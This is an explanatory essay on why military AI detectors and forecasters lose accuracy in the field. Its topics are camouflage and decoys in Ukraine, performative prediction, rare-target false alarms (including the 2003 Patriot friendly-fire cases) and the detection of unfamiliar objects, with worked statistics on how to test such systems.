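A prediction is "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. Military forecasts often make the predicted event less likely, as when a commander reinforces a road because he expects an attack there and the enemy then doesn't attack.

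Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's output, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

This is the model's average error under the conditions that its own use creates. Testers who score a new model on older recordings measure its error on D(θ₀) instead, where θ₀ is the model or method the force was using when it made the recordings. The test can mislead if switching from θ₀ to θ changes how the enemy behaves.

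Retraining sometimes solves the problem. Suppose the enemy would attack a road in 60% of weeks without warnings, and the defenders prevent attacks in 5% of weeks for every 10 percentage points of risk the model forecasts. If the model forecasts 60%, the defenders cut attacks to 30% of weeks. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 30%, so the defenders relax and attacks rise to 45%. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the attack rate both settle at 40%.

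Now suppose that every 10-point increase in forecast risk lowers the attack rate by 10 points. A forecast of 60% cuts attacks to zero, so the retrained model forecasts zero. The defenders then leave, and the attack rate returns to 60%. The model keeps alternating between the two forecasts and is wrong every time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data change little enough when the model changes and the loss function meets certain conditions, including strong convexity (roughly, being bowl-shaped). The loss functions of deep neural networks are generally not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not cover these networks. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that if predictions strongly affect what they predict, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

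The 2020 theory also assumes that fielding the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption fits an enemy poorly, because the enemy may need a month to notice that nets help and another to obtain them. The theory explains well why a score from before fielding can mislead, but testers can't use it to calculate how far off the score will be unless they know how the enemy will respond.

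### Camouflage, cages and decoys in Ukraine

Russian crews were fitting metal cages over their tanks' turrets by the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 some tanks, nicknamed "turtle tanks", appeared under complete shells of sheet metal. The crews mainly wanted protection from explosives, but a shell also hides the turret and much of the hull, which a recognition model may need to identify the tank. This change in appearance is a covariate shift, and a test set from 2022 would contain few or no turtle tanks.

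Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. In 2026 he told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged". He said it works well in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. His admission is more credible because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance, but he gave no counts and did not explain what "capture" means.

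His figure is compatible with the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that a detector trained on its Avengers data finds 70% of targets. Suppose 100 vehicles are in an area and analysts can see 60 of them on video. A detector that finds 42 of those has found 70% of the visible vehicles but only 42% of the total.

In June 2026 Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian military vehicles had been painted in patterns resembling the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. The patterns could hide the vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but AI experts said that any vivid pattern would only work for a short time. This is probably because a vivid pattern is easy to recognise once developers have added pictures of it to the training data. A net that makes a truck look like the surrounding bushes is harder to counter, because the image may contain too little information to tell the truck from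 the bushes.

Decoys cause the opposite error, making the model report a target where there is none. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough for defenders to treat the drone as an armed Shahed. According to media reports he cites, such decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand dollars or more.

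This is concept shift. Before the decoys arrived, a radar echo of that kind almost certainly came from an armed drone, but if half the swarm is unarmed, the chance is only 50%. A classifier that labels every such echo "armed" would be close to 100% accurate on recordings from before the decoys and 50% accurate on the new swarms.

Maurin argues that a decoy may work at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. But if the decoy and the armed drone produce the same echo, more radar data won't separate them, and defenders need a camera or another clue. Maurin fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in their success, but he states plainly that their effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis.

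Dummies on the ground are also common. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian forces were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher placed in plain view near working equipment that was much better hidden. These reports are evidence that Russian forces are trying such decoys, but not of how often the decoys fool a model.

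The dummy launcher can also cause a test to count a mistake as a success. If testers mark each image only as "launcher present" or "no launcher", a model gets full credit for detecting the dummy while missing a real launcher hidden in the same image. Testers need to label the dummy and the real launcher separately and check which one the model found.

Decoys can also degrade the next model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists camouflage and deception among the ways an enemy could corrupt training data and labels. If analysts label dummies as launchers in both the training and test sets, the retrained model will report more dummies as launchers, and the test will score those reports as correct.

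A military's own systems improve too, so an old low score can be as out of date as an old high one. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). By late 2026, a speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, described AI marking a target from a kilometre away that the operator might not even see. The two speakers may have meant different drones and different targets, so the comparison only suggests progress.

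### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the best-known trial of a detector against people trying to defeat it. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh, Root challenged them to reach the sensor and touch it without being detected.

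All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The detector had been trained on people walking normally, and none of the eight looked like that.

Eight successes out of eight is meaningful statistical evidence despite the small sample. If the detector had a 40% chance of spotting each Marine independently, all eight would have got through only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of the time. The attempts were not all independent, however, because two Marines under one box count as a single attempt. If the eight Marines made six separate attempts, the probability rises to 4.7%, which still makes a detection rate of 40% or more against these tricks unlikely.

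The trial is much weaker evidence of how the detector would perform against an enemy. The Marines knew where the sensor was, had spent six days in front of it and faced no danger if it spotted them. Somersaulting for 300 metres is also a slow and exhausting way to attack, and a human sentry would probably have noticed people giggling under a box. The published account does not mention a control group of Marines who walked up to the sensor normally on the seventh day. Such a group would have shown whether the detector worked at all against the behaviour it was trained on.

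Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and models have improved enormously since then, but the lesson about testing still applies. A detector trained on data from the first six days would have scored well on held-out images of walking Marines, yet one day of letting the Marines choose their own behaviour exposed its weakness. Developers could then have added boxes and fir trees to the training data, but they would have needed another such day to learn whether the new detector was any harder to defeat.

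### Raven Sentry

Decision models face the same problem, with the added difficulty that their users try to prevent the outcome being forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where a doctor predicts an illness to prevent it. A forecast can then look wrong because it helped prevent the outcome.

Raven Sentry was an American system that warned of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024. The system combined records of earlier attacks with weather data, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely, for example, when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30% illuminated and it was not raining.

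Spahr reported that by October 2020 the system was about 70% accurate, roughly the same as human analysts, but much faster. According to The Economist's 2024 report on the article, this meant that when the system gave an attack its highest probability, between 80% and 90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time.

The 70% is therefore the precision of the system's strongest warnings. It does not show how many attacks came without a warning. It also suggests that the system was overconfident, because attacks should have followed 80% to 90% of those warnings. How good the figure is depends on how often the Taliban attacked. A precision of 70% is impressive for a district attacked in one week out of twenty, but not for one attacked in two weeks out of three.

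Acting on the warnings could also have lowered the score. Suppose 80 out of 100 strong warnings would have been right if nobody had acted on them, but reinforcements led the Taliban to call off ten of those attacks. The measured precision would be 70%, and the ten most useful warnings would count as false alarms.

The Economist's explanation implies that Raven Sentry's users scored live warnings against the attacks that followed. If so, the system was tested on later data than it was trained on, which is a strength because it could not have trained on attacks that had not yet happened. But one accuracy figure for one date does not show whether accuracy was rising or falling, and the system had little time to go stale because its use ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021.

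Some of the patterns it used may also change slowly. Guards can see insurgents more easily under a full moon, so insurgents have a reason to keep attacking on dark nights even if they know the guards expect it. Patterns that insurgents can change without a disadvantage, such as which phone or road they use, are likely to become outdated much sooner. Spahr expected adversaries to learn to trick such systems and corrupt their data.

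### A forecaster of Russian drone attacks

In October 2026 Ukraine and NATO presented Model No. 13, which forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front line. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing the defence ministry, reported that it uses past data, the weather and current battlefield conditions. It forecasts how intensively the Russians will use drones, which types they will use, and where and when the drones will appear. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*, reported that the model was ready to be connected to the army's systems.

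The ministry said that developers had checked the model on real data, then refined it. Another Ukrainian outlet, Irta-Fax, reported that the model makes its forecasts "with high probability". None of these reports includes a score or specifies whether the test data came from a later period than the training data.

The difference could be large. If developers pick test days at random, the model may train on Monday and Wednesday and then "forecast" Tuesday. Drone units probably stay in the same area for days at a time, so this is much easier than forecasting next week. If the developers used the results of the check to refine the model, they need newer data to test the refined version.

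Testers should also compare the model with the simplest forecast, that next week's attacks will resemble this week's. If that forecast is right 75% of the time and the model is right 78% of the time, the model adds little. The most valuable forecasts predict a change, such as a drone unit moving to a quiet sector, so testers should score these separately.

NATO has been developing another model, possibly related, to analyse Russian movements. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) explains that its creator, Talia Beech, originally built it to study endangered birds. "In simple terms, the birds are now Russian forces," she said. The mathematics may transfer well, but Russian forces, unlike birds, can change their routes because someone has modelled them. NATO describes the project as a "cognitive signal" to Russian forces that it can monitor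 and understand them. If the signal works, the Russians have a reason to move differently, and if they do, the old data becomes less useful.

### Testing in time order

Testers can measure how quickly a model goes stale by keeping their data in chronological order. They train the model on data from months 1 to 6, then test it on months 7, 8 and 9 separately, because averaging the three months would hide the trend. The table shows invented detection rates for a vehicle detector and for two versions retrained on more recent data.

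| Training data | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Months 2 to 7 | – | 83% | 77% |
| Months 3 to 8 | – | – | 82% |

In the first row, the original model loses 15 points between months 7 and 9. With 500 independent targets a month, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so a fall of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

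The last column shows that the original model's score fell mainly because the model was out of date. In month 9 the newest model scores 82% and the original scores 69%, so most of the vehicles are still recognisable. If the newest model had also scored 69%, the vehicles would have become harder for any model trained this way to find, and retraining would not have helped. To tell whether the enemy or the season caused the change, testers also need results from the same months of another year, or scores for similar weather.

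If the force needs a detection rate of at least 75%, these figures suggest retraining every two months. The test should also allow for the time needed for labelling and approval. If these take three months, a model trained on data from months 1 to 6 will not enter service until month 10, so its scores for months 7 to 9 cover a period when nobody could have used it.

Testers should give a forecasting model only the versions of records that existed when it would have made its forecast. A map of Russian positions on 1 July may include corrections that analysts made on 10 July, and using the corrected map would make the test too easy.

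Time-ordered testing cannot predict how the enemy will change in response to the new model, however many months of data it uses. The enemy in months 7 to 9 had never faced the new model and was reacting to the drones, analysts and models already in use, so the test measures how fast the enemy was already changing. A force that moves from a few model-guided drones to thousands gives the enemy a much stronger reason to work out what those drones fail to detect.

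Testers can get some warning by asking a team to defeat the model before the enemy tries, as the Marines did. The National Academies recommend this exercise, known as red-teaming. It will reveal weaknesses, but the team may not think of what the enemy thinks of, and it does not suffer the drawbacks of its tactics as the enemy would. A force can also field the model in some sectors first and compare the trend there with the trend elsewhere. This comparison will understate the effect if crews in the first sectors tell the others what works.

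## Rare targets and the false alarms that balanced tests hide

A model can perform worse in the field than in testing even if the targets look exactly the same. Test sets contain many targets because testers need them to measure the detection rate, but a search of real territory may cover thousands of square kilometres that contain none. This difference in the frequency of targets is called label shift. It can sharply reduce a model's precision, the share of its alarms that are real targets, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

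### From 99% precision to 0.2%

Let π be the prevalence (the share of examined images that contain a target), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N images, πN contain a target, and the model raises alarms on dπN of them. It also raises alarms on f(1 − π)N of the others. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule for precision:

precision = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

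Suppose a force is searching 1,000,000 image tiles for 20 missile launchers, with no more than one launcher per tile. Its model has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The model finds 19 of the launchers, but it also raises alarms on 1% of the 999,980 other tiles, or about 10,000. Only 19 of its roughly 10,019 alarms are right, a precision of about 0.2%. On a balanced test set, in which half the tiles contain a launcher, the same model has a precision of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or about 99%.

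| Launchers per million tiles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

Even the "target-poor" mission in the Air Force's AdaptSAPS kit had targets in 30% of its images. At that rate, this model's precision would still be almost 98%.

For half of the alarms in the search to be right, the model could raise only 19 false ones. That requires a false-alarm rate of 19/999,980, or about 2 in 100,000, roughly 500 times lower than 1%. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because detecting every target would add only one correct alarm. The same arithmetic applies to a system such as Lavender, which rated a whole population.

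### What accuracy and ROC curves conceal

The model in this example classifies 99% of the million tiles correctly. A program that never raises an alarm would classify 99.998% correctly, so it would score higher on accuracy while finding no targets.

Researchers often publish a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the confidence threshold changes. Label shift does not change the curve, which makes it useful for comparing models, but the part that matters in a search is too small to see. On a plot ten centimetres wide, false-alarm rates below 2 in 100,000 occupy a strip 0.002 millimetres wide.

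The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that the model scores a random target higher than a random non-target. If two models' curves differ only inside that strip, where one detects 90% of the launchers and the other detects none, their areas differ by less than 0.00002, so a paper might report both as 0.999.

Other summary scores can also hide false alarms. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that look for whatever object a user names in words. On forest images with no people in them, one detector, GLIP, marked about 21 "people" per image at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Detectors with similar overall accuracy produced very different numbers of false alarms.

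### Alarms per square kilometre and per hour

An analyst's workload depends on the number of false alarms, which can't be worked out from the rate per image alone. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They assume images 64 metres across, each overlapping the next by half. Without the overlap, there would be about a quarter as many images and, at the same accuracy, about a quarter as many errors. Engineers avoid this ambiguity by counting false alarms per square kilometre.

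For a sensor that monitors continuously, false alarms per hour are a more useful measure, but a fair comparison must also account for the area covered. A drone that raises two false alarms an hour while searching 10 square kilometres performs worse than one that raises five while searching 100.

In video, counting every false detection can overstate how often the operator is interrupted. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a detector with 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute for each drone at two frames per second. If software groups the detections, a rock mistaken for a person in 50 successive frames may produce only one alert. The paper therefore recommends measuring false alerts per minute after such grouping.

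Some infrared researchers define "false-alarm rate" as the share of an image's pixels that the model wrongly marks. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that this measure can undercount small false alarms and penalise large ones too heavily. Even a rate of 10 pixels per million allows one three-pixel false target in every frame of 640 by 512 pixels.

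### A search for Chinese missile sites

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, used a neural network to search satellite images of 88,643 square kilometres of south-eastern China, opposite Taiwan. The area contained 16 known missile sites, or about one per 5,500 square kilometres. They had trained the network on 94 sites elsewhere in China and 376 images of ground five kilometres from those sites.

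When the researchers tested the network on held-out parts of this collection, it detected 96.7% of the sites and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the other images. On a balanced test set, those rates would give a precision of 99.7%. The researchers expected far too many false alarms in the search, so they increased the confidence threshold from 50% to 99%. The network still raised 9,278 alarms on 19.7 million overlapping images. A second program merged neighbouring alarms into 2,079 candidate locations, of which 15 were real sites, a precision of about 0.7%. The second program lost the 16th site because it discarded isolated alarms, and the network had detected that site in only one image, though with 99.999% confidence.

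The search still succeeded because a person could check each candidate in little more than a second. Four novices took an average of 42 minutes to go through the list, while three students with some experience of satellite images had needed about 57 hours to search the same area by eye. Both groups had an F1 score of about 90%. The students were not professional analysts, so the time saved might be different for an intelligence agency.

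Low precision would have mattered much more if checking had been slow. If inspecting each candidate took a drone half an hour, checking all 2,079 would take over 1,000 hours. Delay also matters more for mobile launchers, which may drive away before the check is finished, than for missile sites with concrete launch pads.

Cannaday and colleagues repeated the search with a newer network. They then trained separate detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and used those detectors to check each candidate.

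| Method | Real sites found, out of 16 | False candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 15 | about 2,060 | 0.7% |
| 2020 network | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| 2020 network and parts, keeping every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 2020 network and parts, best F1 score | 15 | 11 | 58% |

The 2020 network averaged 99.4% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 98.2% for the 2017 network. This gain of about one percentage point in test accuracy came with a sixfold drop in false candidates, though the threshold and the clustering program had also changed.

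The last two rows probably make performance look somewhat better than it is, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of detectors and methods on the same 16 sites, and these are among the best. The sample is also small, so finding all 16 sites is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 83%.

Checking candidates in stages is an old idea in radar. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, set a low threshold in the first stage to catch most targets, which let in many false alarms. Two later stages cut false alarms per square kilometre by a factor of 100. In the launcher example, such a cut would leave 100 false alarms. If the later stages kept all 19 launchers, precision would rise to 16%.

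### How many empty images a test needs

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many images without targets. If a model raises no false alarms on n independent images, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n, because a model with a rate of 3/n would raise no false alarms on n images only 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 2 in 100,000, they need 3/0.00002 = 150,000 images with no false alarms. With the 376 empty images in the 2017 collection, testers could not have shown a rate below 0.8%, even if the model had raised no false alarms.

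A model that barely meets the requirement would almost always fail this test. Even a model with half the permitted false-alarm rate, 1 in 100,000, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 150,000 images without a false alarm. To measure the rate to within about 10%, testers need around 100 false alarms, which would take 5 million images at a rate of 2 in 100,000.

The images also have to be independent, because one oddly shaped factory can set off alarms in several overlapping images. In the 2017 search there were more than four alarms for every candidate location. If each image covers a separate square 256 metres across, 150,000 of them cover about 9,800 square kilometres. Novak and colleagues had 339 targets but only five square kilometres of background. Even if they had found no false alarms in that area, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.6 per square kilometre,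 which still allows 6,000 false alarms over 10,000 square kilometres. Mine-detection researchers face the same problem, and *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* presents methods for deciding how large the area without mines should be.

Images without targets are much easier to get than images of enemy launchers, and testers only need to examine the ones that set off alarms. They must check these because some may show real targets missing from their records. Two of the 16 Chinese sites were missing from the public list that Marcum and colleagues started with, and a tester who relied on the list would have counted both as false alarms.

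### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Rare targets contributed to a deadly failure long before deep learning. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, according to *Patriot Plane Postmortem* (2003). Three aircrew died. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, which bombed a radar in response.

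The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified the aircraft it fired on as incoming missiles. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistaken attacks.

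Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. A test with 1,000 friendly flights would therefore have had about a 95% chance of showing no such error. Yet two of the 11 aircraft and missiles that Patriot fired on in these figures, or 18%, were friendly.

The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, when many objects on the radar are hostile and the crew has little time, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, said at the time that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". To use that knowledge, a crew had to question the software, which had identified the aircraft as missiles.

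The ratio was one of several causes. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and Patriot units received little information from other air-defence systems. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing these faults, which would lower the false-alarm rate, and giving operators more control.

### Correcting a model for a new prevalence

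Developers can adjust a model's stated probabilities if they know how common each class is in the field. They multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one:

adjusted score for class y = P(y|x) × π_new(y)/π_old(y).

They then divide each score by the sum of the scores, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of launcher and non-launcher tiles gives a tile a 99.9% chance of containing a launcher. In the search, the prevalence of launcher tiles is 0.00002 instead of 0.5. To adjust for this, we multiply the probability of each class by its prevalence in the search divided by its prevalence in training. This gives 0.999 × 0.00002/0.5 = 0.00004 for "launcher" and 0.001 × 0.99998/0.5 = 0.002 for "no launcher". The adjusted probability of a launcher is 0.00004/0.00204, or about 2%.

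This adjustment gives the force a realistic idea of how far to trust an alarm, but it does not make the model better at telling launchers from trucks. The tiles are still ranked in the same order of suspicion, so the force can only reduce false alarms by raising the threshold and missing some launchers. The adjustment also depends heavily on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If the model's confidence had been 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the adjusted probability would have been 17% instead of 2%, and a balanced test of 1,000 images is far too small to show which confidence level is right.

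The method assumes that launchers and everything else look the same in the field as in training. If crews have covered their launchers with nets, the model's probabilities will be wrong, and adjusting for prevalence can't correct them. New backgrounds can also increase false alarms. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, a threshold set to give one false detection per frame gave up to 3.08 at new locations.

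The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless objects. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests a way to spot disguised uncrewed boats by checking whether a vessel moves as its apparent type should. The false-alarm rate was 4.9% overall but 12.3% for recreational boats. A harbour with 200 recreational boats a day would get about 25 false alarms a day from them, compared with about 10 if the overall rate applied. The paper recommends setting the thresholds from local harmless traffic.

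The force often does not know the prevalence, because the purpose of the search is to find out how many launchers there are. If the area might contain from 2 to 200 launchers, the adjusted probability for the tile in the example could be from 0.2% to 17%.

Estimating prevalence from the number of alarms can work when targets are common, but it fails here. The model raises about 10,000 false alarms, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 100 either way, five times the number of launchers. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the estimate by a similar amount. If the true rate is 1.01% instead of 1%, the estimate rises from 20 launchers to about 126. Analysts can get a much better estimate by checking every alarm. If they confirm 19 launchers and the 95% detection rate still holds, the area probably contains about 20.

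## Objects the model has never seen

Adjusting a model for a new prevalence only works if every object in the field belongs to a class in the training data. In practice, the field will also contain objects that the developers left out, such as a new launcher, a neutral country's truck or a combine harvester. An ordinary classifier can only assign each of these to a class it was trained on.

The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. For an image x, the network produces a score z_k, called a logit, for each of its K classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

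p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)].

The model's probabilities add up to 100% whatever the image shows. If the classes are tank, truck and howitzer, the model still divides 100% among those three when the image shows a harvester. A result of 97% for "tank" means that the image fits "tank" much better than it fits "truck" or "howitzer", but it may fit all three badly.

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) states that target recognition algorithms of the time assumed the same classes in training and testing. Radar engineers call an object outside the target list a "confuser". *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) argues that models need to reject confusers because nobody knows in advance which targets a live environment will contain.

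### Rejection and calibration

Open-set recognition means identifying objects from known classes while rejecting objects that belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier assigns a known class to every input, even one far from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in 2013. They used the term "open space risk" for the risk of assigning known classes to inputs far from the training data, and proposed penalising a classifier for this risk as well as for its errors on the training data.

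Out-of-distribution detection is broader than open-set recognition. It flags any input unlike the training data, so that nobody relies on the model's answer. A T-72 covered in snow or sheet metal may be out of distribution, but an open-set recogniser should still identify it as a T-72.

Most methods for either task use the same rule, which *Open Horizons* (2025) sets out. The software calculates an unfamiliarity score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≤ τ, it reports the class with the highest logit; otherwise, it reports "unknown".

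It might seem simpler to rely on the model's confidence. That requires calibration, so that for every level of confidence c

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Suppose a model is calibrated on known vehicles and gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. If 30 of the images show vehicles that aren't on its list of possible answers, those 30 answers are all wrong. About 90% of the other 70 are correct, so the model gets only about 63 of the 100 right.

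Developers often correct a model's calibration by dividing all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, which they choose using held-out data. This tunes the correction to the conditions in that data. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration generally got worse as images moved further from the training data, and that a model well calibrated on familiar images could be poorly calibrated on shifted ones. The overconfident program in General Simpson's account is an extreme case of this problem.

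### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

The oldest common detector uses the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − max p_k(x).

It assumes that the model will spread probability over several classes when given an unfamiliar object. This assumption fails when the object shares one strong feature with a single class, as a new tracked vehicle might with "tank".

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

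E(x) = −T log[exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)],

where T is a temperature, often 1. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 6 and 5 and another has 4, 0 and −1. The maximum softmax probability is 97.6% for both, because the differences between the logits are the same. Their energies are −10.02 and −4.02, so an energy detector would treat the second image as less familiar. The method assumes that unfamiliar objects produce low logits in general, which training does not guarantee.

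Other detectors measure distance. Before it calculates the logits, the network turns an image into a list of numbers, φ(x), called its features. The developer averages the features of the training images in each class c to get a centre μ_c, and the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

s(x) = min over c of ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖.

A refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the training features vary in each direction. Both versions assume that a new kind of object will have features far from those of known objects. But a network trained to separate tanks from trucks may have learned little beyond tracks and wheels. A tracked howitzer's features could then fall among those of tanks, because training did not reward the network for representing the difference.

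Reconstruction methods compress an image and rebuild it, on the assumption that a network trained on known classes will rebuild anything else badly. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. This works less well as the network gets better at rebuilding, since a network that can rebuild a T-62 can probably also rebuild a T-72. Density methods estimate how probable an image is and flag improbable ones. They can fail on simple images, such as a smooth patch of bare ground, which they may rate as highly probable even if the training data contained only vehicles.

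### Held-out vehicles, ships and aircraft

Researchers usually test a detector by leaving some classes out of training and using them as the unknowns. They often report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the detector gives a random unknown object a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%.

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained classifiers on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, with up to 25 images of each, and used the other three as unknowns. The choice of types varied at random across 250 runs. Inkawhich detected unknowns with a version of the maximum softmax probability, and also tried outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images (here mostly ships) to the training set and trains the network to give every class an equal probability for them. The table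 shows AUROC in per cent with 25 images per type.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |

After ordinary training, the network was usually more confident about random noise than about real vehicles. Outlier exposure almost completely fixed this but added only 2.3 points on held-out vehicles. With a single training image per type, the AUROC was still 98.5% for noise but only 56% for held-out vehicles.

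Researchers call unknowns that resemble the known classes "near" and those that do not "far". For an MSTAR classifier, another tank is a near unknown and a tree is a far one. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) adds a "fine-grained" category, which would apply to two variants of the same tank.

A model with an AUROC of 84% can still mistake many unfamiliar vehicles for known ones. A more practical measure is FPR95, which *SASep* (2025) defines as the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known objects. If the scores for known and unknown objects followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 84% would mean an FPR95 of about 59%, while an AUROC of 99.5% would mean an FPR95 of about 2%.

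Near unknowns matter most, partly because an earlier stage usually searches the landscape and passes on only objects that look like vehicles, so most trees never reach the classifier. Mistakes about near unknowns are also more serious. Firing at a tree wastes a shell, but an armoured ambulance can share its hull with a troop carrier, and mistaking it for one could kill the people inside. Shaya's partial-library experiment suggests that networks readily misidentify such vehicles, since they misidentified even vehicles they had trained on at another angle.

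A pooled score can hide poor detection of near unknowns. A detector that flags 99% of 900 far unknowns and 40% of 100 near ones flags 93% overall.

The results for ships are less encouraging than those for the MSTAR vehicles. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They trained classifiers on two of the classes and treated the third as unknown, then repeated this for each class. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the best of six pretrained networks.

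| Dataset and unknown class | Softmax | Distance to class centre |
|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9 | 59.6 |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1 | 66.3 |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8 | 57.9 |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4 | 48.0 |

Distance gave the better result in four of the six cases, but on tankers it gave the best result in the table with one dataset and its own worst with the other. Three of the softmax scores are below 50%, so in those cases even the best network was typically more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones. The figures somewhat overstate the performance a navy could expect, because the best network differed from row to row and a navy could not know which to choose before meeting the unknown ship.

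The researchers also repeated each prediction ten times with random parts of the classifier switched off, to see whether the answers varied more for unknown ships. This method scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. They switched off parts of only the small final classifier, so the result does not rule out the method when applied to a whole network.

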